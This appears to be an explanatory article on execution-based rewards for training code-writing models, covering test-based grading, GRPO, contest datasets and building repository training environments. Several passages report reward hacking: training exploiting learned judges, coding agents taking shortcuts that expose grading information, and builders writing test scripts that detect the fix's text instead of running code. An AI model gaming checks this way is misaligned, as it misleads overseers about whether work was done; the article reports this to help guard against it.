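# Execution-based rewards for code: unit tests, sandboxes and generated test suites

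## How does running a program become a reward?

An execution-based reward is a score assigned to a program by running it. Developers use these scores to train language models to write code. The model receives a task and writes a program, the program runs on a set of tests, and a fixed rule turns the results into a number. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the model so that programs with high scores become more likely. The method needs tests, but not a worked solution to copy or a person to read the code. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, call this method a standard recipe for training a model further after its initial training on text.

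In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the finished program. A task's test suite is all the tests that score it.

### One problem, from prompt to verdict

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a problem called Backspace from the contest site Codeforces. Given two strings of lowercase letters, s and t, a program must decide whether someone typing s could end up with t by pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. Each Backspace deletes the last letter still on the line. For "ababa" and "ba" the answer is YES, because pressing Backspace in place of the first and fourth letters leaves "ba". For "ababa" and "bb" it is NO. The strings can have up to 100,000 letters, and the program has 2 seconds and 256 MB of memory.

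The prompt contains this statement and one example of input with its correct output, but not the tests that will grade the program. The policy replies with text, usually some reasoning followed by code. A correct program works backwards from the ends of the strings. If the last letters match, it drops both. If they differ, it drops the last two letters of s, because pressing Backspace in place of the last letter also deletes the one before it. If t runs out, the answer is YES.

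Next, the grader finds the code in the reply. *Magistral* (2025), a report by the French company Mistral on its first reasoning model, describes the procedure. The reply must have a marked reasoning part and then at least one code block, or it scores 0 and grading stops. The grader takes the first code block and, if the language is C++, allows 10 seconds to compile it. It then picks 20 tests at random and runs the program on each, with a limit of 4 seconds and 300 MB per test. It uses the same 20 tests for every attempt in a group, so no attempt gets an easier set. The program runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system, because nobody has checked what the code does.

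Each test consists of an input and an expected output. The grader runs the program on the input and compares what it prints with the expected output. The Backspace problem allows answers in upper or lower case, so a character-by-character comparison would reject a correct program that prints "yes". When a problem has several right answers, the grader needs a checker, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable.

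The run ends in one of a handful of verdicts:

| Verdict | What happened | How a Backspace program could get there |
|---|---|---|
| Compile error | The code does not translate into a runnable program | A missing semicolon in C++ |
| Crash (runtime error) | The program stops partway with an error | It reads the last letter of an empty string |
| Wrong output | The program finishes but prints something else | It forgets that Backspace also deletes an earlier letter, and answers YES for "ababa" and "bb" |
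| Time limit exceeded | The program is still running at the deadline | It tries every combination of key presses |
| Memory limit exceeded | The program asks for more memory than the limit | It stores every string that s could turn into |
| Accepted | Every output is right and within the limits | It works backwards from the last letters |

This all-or-nothing rule comes from programming contests. The practice site CSES, for instance, counts a submission as correct only if it passes every test, usually within one second and 512 MB of memory, according to *Investigating the Energy Consumption of C++ and Java Solutions* (2024).

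### Functions and repositories

Backspace requires a whole program that reads input and prints output, but other tasks require only a single function. One example is HumanEval, a set of hand-written problems that OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). If Backspace took this form, the policy would write a function `can_type(s, t)`, and the test file would contain lines such as `assert can_type("ababa", "ba") == True`. A false assertion raises an error, and the test fails. Because the grader compares returned values, it can ignore how a program prints them.

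The third format is a change to an existing software project. The policy receives a repository (the project's files and their history) and a request, and must produce a patch (a set of edits). *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes the usual grading. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the task author's reference patch is applied, so they check for the requested behavior. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference patch, so they catch patches that break something else. Suppose a text editor crashes when someone presses Backspace on an empty line. A fail-to-pass test would repeat that keypress, and pass-to-pass tests would check that typing and saving still work.

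This kind of rollout is much longer than a reply to a contest problem. The policy reads files, runs commands and edits code, and in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, it takes tens to hundreds of such steps before receiving a single reward. In *Train What You Deploy* (2026), which describes how a production coding agent was trained, the grader extracts the agent's edits, applies them in a fresh sandbox and runs both groups of tests there.

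### From verdict to update

The simplest rule for turning verdicts into a number is the binary reward. Let a task have K tests, and let $s_k(y)$ be 1 if program y passes test k and 0 if it does not. Then

$$R(y) = 1 \text{ if } s_1(y) = s_2(y) = \dots = s_K(y) = 1, \text{ and } R(y) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A program that passes 19 of 20 tests scores 0, the same as one that does not compile. Some early systems, starting with *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), instead gave different scores to different kinds of failure. Mistral's version gives 0.1 for a well-formed reply and a further 0.9 if the program passes all its tests.

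A reward of 1 means little by itself, because on an easy problem almost any attempt earns it. The training algorithm needs to know whether an attempt did better than the policy usually does on that problem. Older methods trained a second network, the critic, to predict this. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced for mathematics in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), dispenses with the critic. The policy attempts the same problem several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. The group-relative advantage of attempt i is

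$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread.

If two of eight attempts at Backspace pass, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each passing attempt is 0.75 above the mean and each failing one is 0.25 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, gives advantages of about +1.73 for each pass and −0.58 for each failure. The advantages sum to zero over the group.

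The update then raises the probability of the text in attempts with positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, in proportion to the advantage. GRPO also limits the credit it gives for moving the policy away from the version that wrote the attempts. Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage, so in the two passing attempts the algorithm reinforces the reasoning, the comments and any clumsy lines along with the idea that solved the problem. The advantage also doesn't identify which line made each of the other six attempts fail. Training can separate the useful parts from the accidental ones only over many attempts and problems.

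If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is 0. The group then doesn't change the policy, however much computation it took to generate and run the programs. Mistral discards such groups before they reach a training batch. A problem is therefore useful only while the policy solves it sometimes. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.25, a group of eight contains both passes and failures about 90% of the time. At a probability of 0.01, this falls to about 8%, and doubling the group to 16 attempts raises it only to about 15%.

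Methods differ in how they calculate the advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If only one of the eight attempts had passed, its advantage would have been 2.65 instead of 1.73. Mistral subtracts the group mean but rescales over a larger batch instead of dividing by the group's standard deviation. A related method, RLOO, compares each attempt with the average of the others. In the example, this gives +0.86 for a pass and −0.29 for a failure, which are 8/7 times the values before division by the standard deviation.

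Progress needs a measure too, and the usual one is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. Evaluators generate n programs, count the number c that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n all fail. For the eight attempts at Backspace, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. The OpenAI paper used 200 programs per problem because small samples give noisy estimates.

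### Why run the code at all?

A developer could instead compare the program's text with a known solution, or ask another model to judge it. Text comparison works badly for code because changing a single character can break a program, and two correct programs may have almost no lines in common. Le and colleagues cite several studies that found very little correlation between textual similarity and correct behavior.

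A learned judge is a more serious alternative to running the code, but reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the score, including the judge's mistakes. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek said it avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen large-scale training exploit them, a failure known as reward hacking. Retraining the judge would also have taken more computing power and complicated the system. A later training stage did use a model of human preferences for general conversation, but DeepSeek limited that reward to the last 400 of 1,700 steps to reduce the risk of reward hacking. In the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), Masud, Wasi and colleagues add that a judge's scores can drift as models change, unlike the results of compilers and tests, which don't depend on a model. They recommend execution as the main reward wherever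 usable tests exist.

The case for execution-based rewards is sound but easy to overstate, because running the code removes a judge's errors but not errors in the tests or the machinery that runs them. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", but *LEGO-RL* (2026) reported coding agents that took shortcuts exposing grading information, and environment faults that made the reward independent of what the agent did.

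A program can pass every test and still be wrong, even if the tests run flawlessly. Suppose a program for Backspace prints YES if s ends with t and NO otherwise. It wrongly prints NO when s is "abc" and t is "a", since pressing Backspace instead of the "c" produces "a". But it correctly answers all four pairs of strings in the problem statement's example. A test suite made of that example alone would give it full reward, and training would make such programs more common. More tests would expose this mistake, but they could never cover every input, since there are about 141 trillion possible strings s of ten letters alone.

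Passing a test suite is evidence that a program is correct, but the strength of that evidence depends on the suite. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold and corrected some faulty reference solutions. Measured pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%, because some programs that passed the original tests were wrong. Passing gives no evidence about qualities the tests leave out, which commonly include security and readability.

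### From AlphaCode to current practice

Early work on reinforcement learning for program writing used small, specialized languages. In early 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode attempted full contest problems in C++ and Python, but it used execution mainly to select programs after training. It generated up to millions of candidates per problem and discarded the roughly 99% that failed the example tests. Its training included a form of reinforcement learning, but on a fixed collection of human submissions. CodeRL, in July 2022, used execution during training. The model sampled programs, unit tests scored them, and a critic estimated which parts deserved credit. Its 770-million-parameter model reached a pass@1 of just over 2% on APPS, a benchmark of programming problems. A successor, *RLTF* (2023), reduced compile errors and crashes more readily than logic errors, and the share of programs that ran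 but gave wrong answers rose. DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, combined test suites with GRPO at a far larger scale. Its training data included 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, and each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions.

Laboratories' reports from 2026 keep this core and apply it more widely. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) argues that execution rewards suit most coding tasks, not just contest problems, and describes using models to generate the missing tests. Rufus-Air gives a reward of 1.0 if all tests pass on the final state of the sandbox and 0.0 otherwise, with no judge. *CodeMidas* (2026) likewise uses GRPO with synthesized tests and no learned verifier. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek defines a training task as a problem, an environment and a verification system, and reports demand for millions of concurrent sandboxes. It introduced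 no new training algorithm for this model and attributes essentially all the gains at this stage to more numerous, more varied and more verifiable tasks and environments.

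## Where do self-contained coding problems and their tests come from?

Most self-contained training problems come from programming contests and the practice sites that grew up around them. Backspace is a typical example. A contest gives competitors five to ten such problems and about three hours, as Li, Choi and colleagues describe, and a server runs every submission on hidden tests. Thousands of people must be able to solve each problem without asking its author questions, so the statement specifies the input format, the range of every value and the required output. The author must also set a task that a machine can judge, because nobody could read that many programs.

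The competitors' programs stay on the site after the contest, and they are as useful as the problems. CodeContests, the dataset that DeepMind built for AlphaCode, has about 920 human submissions per training problem, roughly a third of them correct. A correct submission can act as a reference solution, because its output on any valid input is the expected output. The incorrect submissions help check a test suite, since a good one should reject them.

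### The main collections

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) gathered 10,000 problems from open sites including Codeforces, Kattis, AtCoder and Codewars for *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*. They wrote a separate parser for each site, dropped problems that relied on a picture, and spent six months refining the dataset. APPS has 232,421 human solutions and 131,777 tests. The 5,000 evaluation problems average 21.2 tests each, which leaves only about five for each of the 5,000 training problems. The shortage of training tests mattered little in 2021, because models were trained to imitate the human solutions, which requires no tests.

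CodeContests followed in 2022, with 13,328 training problems from Codeforces and two older datasets. On average, each has 2 example tests from the problem statement, 14.8 hidden tests and 79.1 tests that DeepMind generated. *TACO* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2023) then merged APPS and CodeContests with new problems scraped from CodeChef, HackerRank and other sites. It has 26,443 problems, only 29.5% of them newly scraped.

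Later collections are often narrower. *LeetCodeDataset* (2025) covers over 90% of the Python problems on LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. Open-R1, a Hugging Face project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 in the open, released codeforces-cots, which pairs nearly 10,000 Codeforces problems with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. According to *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the training set for DeepCoder, an open 14-billion-parameter model from 2025, consists of 24,000 problems filtered from TACO, LiveCodeBench (a benchmark of contest problems) and other contest collections. About 7,400 of them come from TACO, and most of the rest come from a subset named PrimeIntellect.

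Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, counted the tests in five of these datasets:

| Dataset | Problems | Mean tests per problem | Median tests per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 13,328 | 95.9 | 101 |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,641 | 100.1 | 99 |
| codeforces-cots | 9,556 | 51.1 | 43 |
| TACO, training part | 25,443 | 53.4 | 10 |
| DeepCoder, PrimeIntellect subset | 16,252 | 89.7 | 101 |

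The median number of tests per problem is a better guide than the mean. Half of TACO's training problems have ten tests or fewer, but a minority with very many tests raise its mean to a level comparable to that of codeforces-cots. Adding up the rows would overstate the total because the collections overlap heavily.

### The missing official tests

Few of these tests are the ones the contests used. He et al., who collected problems from 13 contest platforms, found that the official tests for most problems are proprietary and impossible to scrape. Codeforces does show hidden tests after a contest ends, but it cuts off any test longer than about 400 characters, and long tests are the ones that catch slow programs. For example, a Backspace program that tries every combination of key presses handles "ababa" instantly but takes far too long on a long string.

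Collectors therefore make their own tests, usually by finding new inputs and running reference solutions to get the outputs. DeepMind altered existing inputs by flipping bits, raising or lowering integers and swapping characters. It kept an altered input only if 30 correct programs all printed the same thing, and stopped at 200 new tests or 10 hours of processor time per problem. For TACO, Li, Fu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write the inputs and also required 30 correct programs to agree. LeetCodeDataset relies on one canonical solution per problem. *Codehacks* (2025) instead collects adversarial tests that people wrote on Codeforces to break particular submissions. In newer pipelines, models write programs that generate the inputs.

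Nearly all of this depends on already having a correct program for the problem. He et al. had at least one for 68% of the problems they gathered and dropped the rest.

A training run could submit the policy's programs to the original site, which has the official tests. He and colleagues used the site to measure how accurate their own tests were, but judged it far too slow for a reward. Training even the small models in *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) could require 150,000 program tests in one run. If a site returned one verdict every ten seconds, that run would spend about 17 days waiting.

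### Cleaning the collection

The first step is to remove duplicates, because each new collection includes older ones. Li, Fu and colleagues found 3,392 problems shared by APPS and CodeContests by first matching web addresses, then comparing the problem statements with spaces and line breaks removed. A duplicated problem counts twice in training. If one copy is in the training set and the other is in the evaluation set, it also inflates the measured score.

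Training sets also have to exclude problems from public benchmarks, so that models aren't tested on problems they have already seen. One way to do this is to split the data by date. DeepMind trained only on material published by July 14, 2021 and tested on problems that appeared after September 21, so no solution to a test problem could have been in the training data. LeetCodeDataset also uses a cutoff date, for example July 1, 2024. The other way is to search for shared text. The version of the Open-R1 collection that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used excludes problems that share an eight-word sequence with a benchmark. This catches copies but can miss reworded problems.

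Next, collectors run the reference solutions against the tests. If a solution fails, either the program or the test is at fault. Li, Fu and colleagues concluded that some solutions the sites had marked correct were wrong or too slow, and they deleted every one that failed. But *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) gives good reason to suspect the tests. In the CodeContests test set, 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions had solutions that were marked correct but failed the tests. Some altered inputs broke the problem's rules, for instance by supplying zero where the statement promised a positive integer, and a correct program may do anything on such an input. Other problems had several right answers, but the tests accepted only one.

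Those problems are common, and they require a checker. For 25.4% of their dataset, He and colleagues needed a special judging function, which they had a language model write. *CodeContests+* (2025) also supplies checkers, along with replacements for DeepMind's altered tests. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues took the easier option and dropped every problem with more than one correct output, which left 5,369 Codeforces problems for training. This is safe, but the policy then gets no practice on tasks such as "print any valid route".

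The last filter removes problems that the policy being trained always or never solves, because a group of attempts that all pass or all fail produces no update. Such groups are very common. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the 7,400 TACO problems, with ten attempts per problem and a chance to revise each program. Under a binary reward, all the attempts in a group received the same reward in typically 60% to 70% of groups. A developer can avoid much of this waste by having the policy attempt every problem several times before training to identify which ones to remove.

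Filtering problems by success rate only once, before training, can be a mistake. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues sampled Fortran programs from Qwen 3 4B before training it, as many as a full training run would use. Only 158 of them, or 0.09%, passed. A filter that required at least one success would have kept at most 158 of the 5,369 problems. Yet the model learned from the full set, and 6.64% of the programs it wrote during training passed. Its main difficulty at the start was presumably Fortran rather than the problems, and that changed as it learned. Two smaller models, however, didn't improve on the same Codeforces problems, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them. These results suggest that developers should measure success rates with the current policy and measure them again as it improves.

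### Writing new problems

Contest authors produce new problems slowly, and developers have already used the existing ones many times. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *X-Coder* whether models could supply the problems, solutions and tests instead.

Their pipeline uses GPT-4o to list the features of 10,000 TACO items, such as "binary search" or "segment tree". GPT-4o then adds related and more specific ideas, expanding the list from about 84,000 features to 583,000. A model first picks a set of features that fit together and explains how one problem could combine them, then writes the problem in a second step. A model that does everything in one step tends to choose few features and write something trivial. With 32,000 problems from each method, training on the two-step problems gave a LiveCodeBench score of 40.1%, against 34.8% for the one-step problems.

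An invented problem has no human solution, so the expected output for each input comes from a vote among several model-written solutions. Wu and colleagues then gave each problem to GPT-5 and discarded the 36.9% on which it passed no tests. They reasoned that a problem is probably ambiguous or incomplete if such a strong model fails it completely. But the filter also discards sound problems that are too hard for GPT-5, which limits the difficulty of those that remain. When the team checked 150 problems by hand, 90% were well defined and 87.3% had a correct reference solution.

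Training had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated worked solutions to 200,000 problems, including the reasoning of the stronger models that wrote them. In the second, it used reinforcement learning with execution rewards on 40,000 problems. The scores below are averages over eight attempts per problem on version 5 of LiveCodeBench:

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
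|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 17.5% | 60.3% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct | 24.0% | 64.2% | 67.5% |

X-Coder shows that synthetic problems can support both imitation and reward-based training, but imitation accounts for over 90% of the gain. It is therefore stronger evidence for using synthetic problems in imitation training than for using them as a source of rewards.

Wu and colleagues compared the synthetic problems with OpenCodeReasoning, a collection of real contest problems with model-written solutions, using imitation alone and a similar amount of text. The 7B model scored 52.5% with 25,000 synthetic problems and eight solutions to each, slightly below the 53.6% it reached with 28,000 real problems. It scored 60.3% with 200,000 synthetic problems and one solution to each. The synthetic problems were no better than real ones individually, but a developer can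 make many more of them, and variety helped more than extra solutions to the same problems.

The method also depends partly on existing problems. The features come from TACO, and the models that write the problems have probably seen contest archives in their own training. The quality of these models matters too. When a smaller open model did all the writing, 32,000 problems raised the 7B model from 17.5% to only 27.7%, compared with 35.9% for the original set of writers. Direct copying does not seem to be a problem, since no LiveCodeBench problem shared more than 7% of its 13-word sequences with any single synthetic problem.

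### One test suite for every language

Existing problems can also be reused across programming languages. Python tests that call a Python function can't check a Fortran program, so Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues judge programs only by what they read and print.

Contest problems already ask for a program that reads input and prints output. A language model rewrites other problems into this form. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, asks for a function `is_not_prime(n)` and includes the test `assert is_not_prime(10) == True`. The rewritten version asks for a program that reads an integer and prints "True" or "False", and the test becomes the input "10" with the output "True". The rewriting worked for 776 of 974 MBPP problems. To add a programming language, a developer then writes a short configuration file with the commands that install the language and run a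 program, plus a few words for the prompt. Adding OCaml and Fortran took about an hour each.

The team trained a separate copy of each model for each language on the 5,369 Codeforces problems, with GRPO and a binary reward. They tested the copies on 499 LiveCodeBench problems in the same format. The table gives pass@1 in percent, with an untrained larger model for comparison:

| Language | Qwen 3 4B, before and after | Qwen 3 8B, before and after | Qwen 3 32B, untrained |
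|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11 → 23 | 11 → 25 | 22 |
| Julia | 10 → 22 | 9 → 25 | 26 |
| R | 10 → 15 | 9 → 19 | 17 |
| OCaml | 1 → 7 | 0 → 7 | 2 |
| Fortran | 0 → 15 | 0 → 17 | 1 |

The 8B model thus matched or beat a model four times its size in every language except Julia, where it came within a point. Unlike in X-Coder, imitation did much worse here. Qwen 3 4B reached only 3% in Fortran after training on 1,987 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 12%. Execution rewards are especially valuable when there is no good teacher model to imitate.

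Much of the improvement was in basic command of the language. In a sample of OCaml programs, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%. Scores also rose on tasks that ask for a function instead of a whole program. On MultiPL-E, a translated version of HumanEval, the 4B model's score in R rose from 36% to 43%.

A test of printed output can't show whether a program is good Julia or Python rewritten in Julia syntax. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues replaced the original time and memory limits with general ones, so a program could earn full reward with an algorithm that Codeforces would have rejected as too slow.

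## How is a software repository turned into a training task?

A task taken from a software project needs the whole project as it was before a particular change, along with every library the project depends on, whereas a contest problem needs little more than a compiler and a set of tests. Most of these tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and record changes to it. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Programmers propose edits in pull requests, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept them. When a merged pull request resolves an issue and adds tests, the issue can serve as the prompt, the edits as the reference solution and the tests as the grader. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from Python issues, established this procedure.

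### From pull request to task

Take the text editor that crashes when someone presses Backspace on an empty line. Suppose a user reports the crash, and a pull request adds a check to `editor.py` and a new test to `test_editor.py`. Turning this into a task takes five steps:

1. Restore the earlier commit, meaning the saved version of the project from just before the change. GitHub's record of the starting commit can be wrong, so *daVinci-Dev* (2026) takes the parent of the pull request's first commit instead.
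2. Separate the fix from the tests. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, sort the edited files by name, and count a file as a test if its path contains a word such as "test". Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, have a language model do the sorting. Here the edit to `editor.py` becomes the gold patch and the edit to `test_editor.py` becomes the test patch.
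3. Build an environment in which the project runs. The usual result is a Docker image, a saved file system from which a computer can start any number of identical sandboxes.
4. Run the tests twice, first with only the test patch applied and then with the gold patch as well.
5. Sort the tests by their two results.

The editor's tests might come out like this:

| Test | Before the fix | After the fix | Use in the task |
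|---|---|---|---|
| Backspace on an empty line | Fails | Passes | Fail-to-pass |
| Typing a word | Passes | Passes | Pass-to-pass |
| Saving a file | Passes | Passes | Pass-to-pass |
| Printing a page | Fails | Fails | None, because the sandbox has no printer |

The fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests form the task's test suite. If no test is fail-to-pass, builders discard the task, because a policy that changed nothing would earn full reward. The policy sees the issue and the old code, but not the test patch. Builders also try to delete later commits, because they contain the fix.

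### Why the environment is the bottleneck

Badertdinov and colleagues counted how many pull requests survived each stage of their pipeline:

| Stage | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 |
| Include tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 |
| From a suitable repository | 583,809 |
| Environment works and at least one test is fail-to-pass | 41,349 |
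| Issue is clear enough | 33,049 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 |

The early stages discard more pull requests but take little compute, because a program can do the filtering without running any of the projects. Of the 583,809 candidates that reached the building stage, 93% failed there. The pipeline made one attempt to set up each repository, which succeeded for only about a fifth of them.

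One reason is that a repository rarely lists everything it needs in one place, as *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) points out. Setup mistakes can also stay hidden. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces one in DataHub, which combines Java, Python and JavaScript. An agent's seventh command installed version 17 of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, and reported no error. But this version had dropped an old hashing method that the project's web interface needed, and the problem appeared only at the fourteenth command. Retrying the last command can't fix such a mistake, and starting over wastes the steps that worked. HerAgent saves a checkpoint after each stage of the setup, returns to the stage that caused the failure, and then reruns the whole setup in a clean container. On one benchmark, this raised the success rate from 46.3% to 70.4%.

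Compiled languages are even harder. *MEnvAgent* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined failures on C++ projects. The compiler ran out of memory in 22% of cases, the project used an unusual build system in 20%, and a large dependency failed to install in 18%.

### How agents build environments

Older pipelines followed a fixed recipe. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) chose a Python version from the year of the commit, installed the packages the project listed, and added any module the tests reported missing. This produced 3,846 working environments from about 6,380 Python tasks. A fixed recipe does much worse across many languages. On 103 repositories in ten languages, a recipe-based pipeline by Badertdinov and colleagues succeeded on 12.1% with one attempt and 15.7% with ten. An agent based on the same language model, which read each error message before choosing its next command, succeeded on up to 27.1%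 with one attempt and 62.7% with ten.

MEnvAgent divides the work among several agents. The first group reads the repository and writes an installation script and a test command. Another agent runs the installation and fixes errors as they appear. The last runs the tests and, if they fail, decides whether the installation or the test command caused the failure. MEnvAgent also tries to adapt an environment it has already built for the same project. In one case, it ran new tests for Home Assistant, a home automation program, in an older environment. The tests stopped because the `pyrainbird` module was missing, and adding one installation command fixed this.

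Guo and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 tasks in ten languages. It built an environment that reproduced the failure and confirmed the fix for 38.4% of them, compared with 29.8% for SWE-Factory, an earlier system. It also took 43% less time than SWE-Factory. With Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model, the success rate was 61% for Python and Go but 7% for C++. Their published dataset has 3,005 tasks.

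In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave up variety of languages to produce more tasks. Their system, Scale-SWE, handles only Python. Its environment-building agent starts in a container with the project's files, reads the installation instructions, installs packages and runs the tests until they pass. The agent may not fix errors by editing the project. A language model then turns the agent's commands into a script that can rebuild the environment. Because this process uses a lot of resources, the agent handles at most ten pull requests per repository. For each of the others, Zhao and colleagues reuse the environment of the pull request with the nearest number, and they discard any pull request whose tests fail there. Other agents write missing tests and the problem description. The pipeline produced 100,000 tasks from 6 million pull requests. The median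 task has 2 fail-to-pass tests and 68 pass-to-pass tests. Four doctoral students checked a random 100 tasks and found 94 valid.

It is hard to check automatically that an environment works, because a test command can finish without an error even when it found no tests to run. AutoBuilder, the system in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), therefore ignores the command's exit code and reads the test framework's structured report. It accepts an environment only if the framework collects more than 90% of the expected tests and the results are the same across runs. Templates for each language and a library of past successful setups helped raise AutoBuilder's success rate from 16.5% to 57.2%. It has built over 100,000 environments in 12 languages.

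A builder that writes its own test script can also cheat, for example by having the script search the source files for the text of the fix. Such a script can tell the old version from the new one without running either. Chen and colleagues have a language model inspect each script for such tricks while the builder is still working, so that the builder can try again. On their benchmark of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that told the two versions apart in 85.0% of cases, or 77.8% after excluding scripts that used these tricks.

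The main projects of 2026 report very different yields:

| Source | Month | Tasks or environments | Languages | Reported yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | January | 3,005 | 10 | 38.4% of benchmark tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues | February | 100,000 | Python | About 10% of filtered pull requests |
| Chen and colleagues | February | 807,693 | 9, plus others | 75.9% of filtered pull requests |
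| Badertdinov and colleagues | February | 32,079 | 20 | 7% of filtered pull requests, before the last two checks |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | July | Over 100,000 | 12 | 57.2% of construction attempts |

These yields can't be used to rank the systems, because each project filtered its candidates and defined success differently. Chen and colleagues let the builder write a new test when the original ones were hard to run, and gave it up to 100 turns to get the script right. Badertdinov and colleagues made one setup attempt per repository and ran its full test suite.

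Costs vary just as widely. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, spent $891,000 to build 45,320 Python environments, or about $20 each. Badertdinov and colleagues worked out the installation once per repository and reused it for every task, which kept the cost of model calls for setting up 21,692 repositories to about $1,900 by their estimate. That excludes about 26,400 hours of Docker builds. *Change2Task* (2026) takes reuse further by deriving several tasks from one later version of a project that already runs.

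Environment building had improved by late 2026 but was still unreliable. In *EnvAgent* (2026), a specialized system built 43.5 of 54 research and open-source environments on average, while the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code built 23.5.

### Real history or inserted bugs

A developer can get more tasks from each environment by deliberately adding bugs. SWE-smith, from April 2025, starts with a project whose tests pass and changes the code until some of them fail. Those tests become the fail-to-pass tests, and the original code is the reference solution. This requires no pull request, and one environment can support hundreds of tasks. SWE-smith has 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories, about 390 each, while the second version of SWE-rebench has about 9 per repository. R2E-Gym, also from April 2025, starts from past commits and has a model write the missing parts of the task, so it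 doesn't need anyone to have filed an issue.

Inserted bugs are less realistic than real ones. No user ever ran into them, so a model has to invent the bug report. They are also less varied. Zhao and colleagues had a language model sort the bugs in several datasets into ten types, and SWE-smith's were heavily weighted toward simple logic errors, with few of the mismatched interfaces and inconsistent internal states that occur in large projects. But real bugs can lack variety too, as they did in SWE-Gym, a hand-built December 2024 collection of real tasks from just 11 repositories.

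*SWE-rebench* (2025) made real tasks more plentiful by replacing the manual work with an automated pipeline. Chen and colleagues cite over 21,000 tasks in it, but Zhao and colleagues count only 7,500 with a working environment.

The agents trained on these collections have improved quickly. The scores below are the percentage of issues resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python issues that people selected for quality:

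| Training tasks | Published | Origin | Repositories | Agent size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | December 2024 | Real | 11 | 32B | 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym | April 2025 | Synthetic | 10 | 32B | 34.4% |
| SWE-smith | April 2025 | Synthetic | 128 | 32B | 40.2% |
| SWE-rebench | May 2025 (agent in August) | Real | 3,500 | 72B | 39.0% |
| Scale-SWE | February 2026 | Real | 5,200 | 30B | 64.0% |
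| daVinci-Env | March 2026 | Real | 12,800 | 72B | 66.0% |

Much of this progress may have come from better starting models and better teachers. Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer comparison by training the same 30-billion-parameter model separately on tasks from three collections, each time to imitate DeepSeek-V3.2's successful solutions. It scored 54.8% with SWE-Gym, 54.6% with SWE-smith and 64.0% with Scale-SWE. They conclude that real tasks are inherently more effective than large numbers of synthetic ones. The similar scores for SWE-Gym and SWE-smith support this, since SWE-smith's tasks are synthetic and about 20 times as numerous. But realism can't explain Scale-SWE's lead over SWE-Gym, because both use real tasks. Scale-SWE has far more tasks and repositories, and either could explain the difference.

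This comparison also used imitation, where the tests are used only to choose which solutions the model copies. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with their pass-or-fail scripts as the reward for a model of the same size, after removing tasks that were too easy or too hard for it. Its score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, rose from about 32% to a peak of 42%. They didn't compare real with synthetic tasks, so it remains open which kind gives the better reward.

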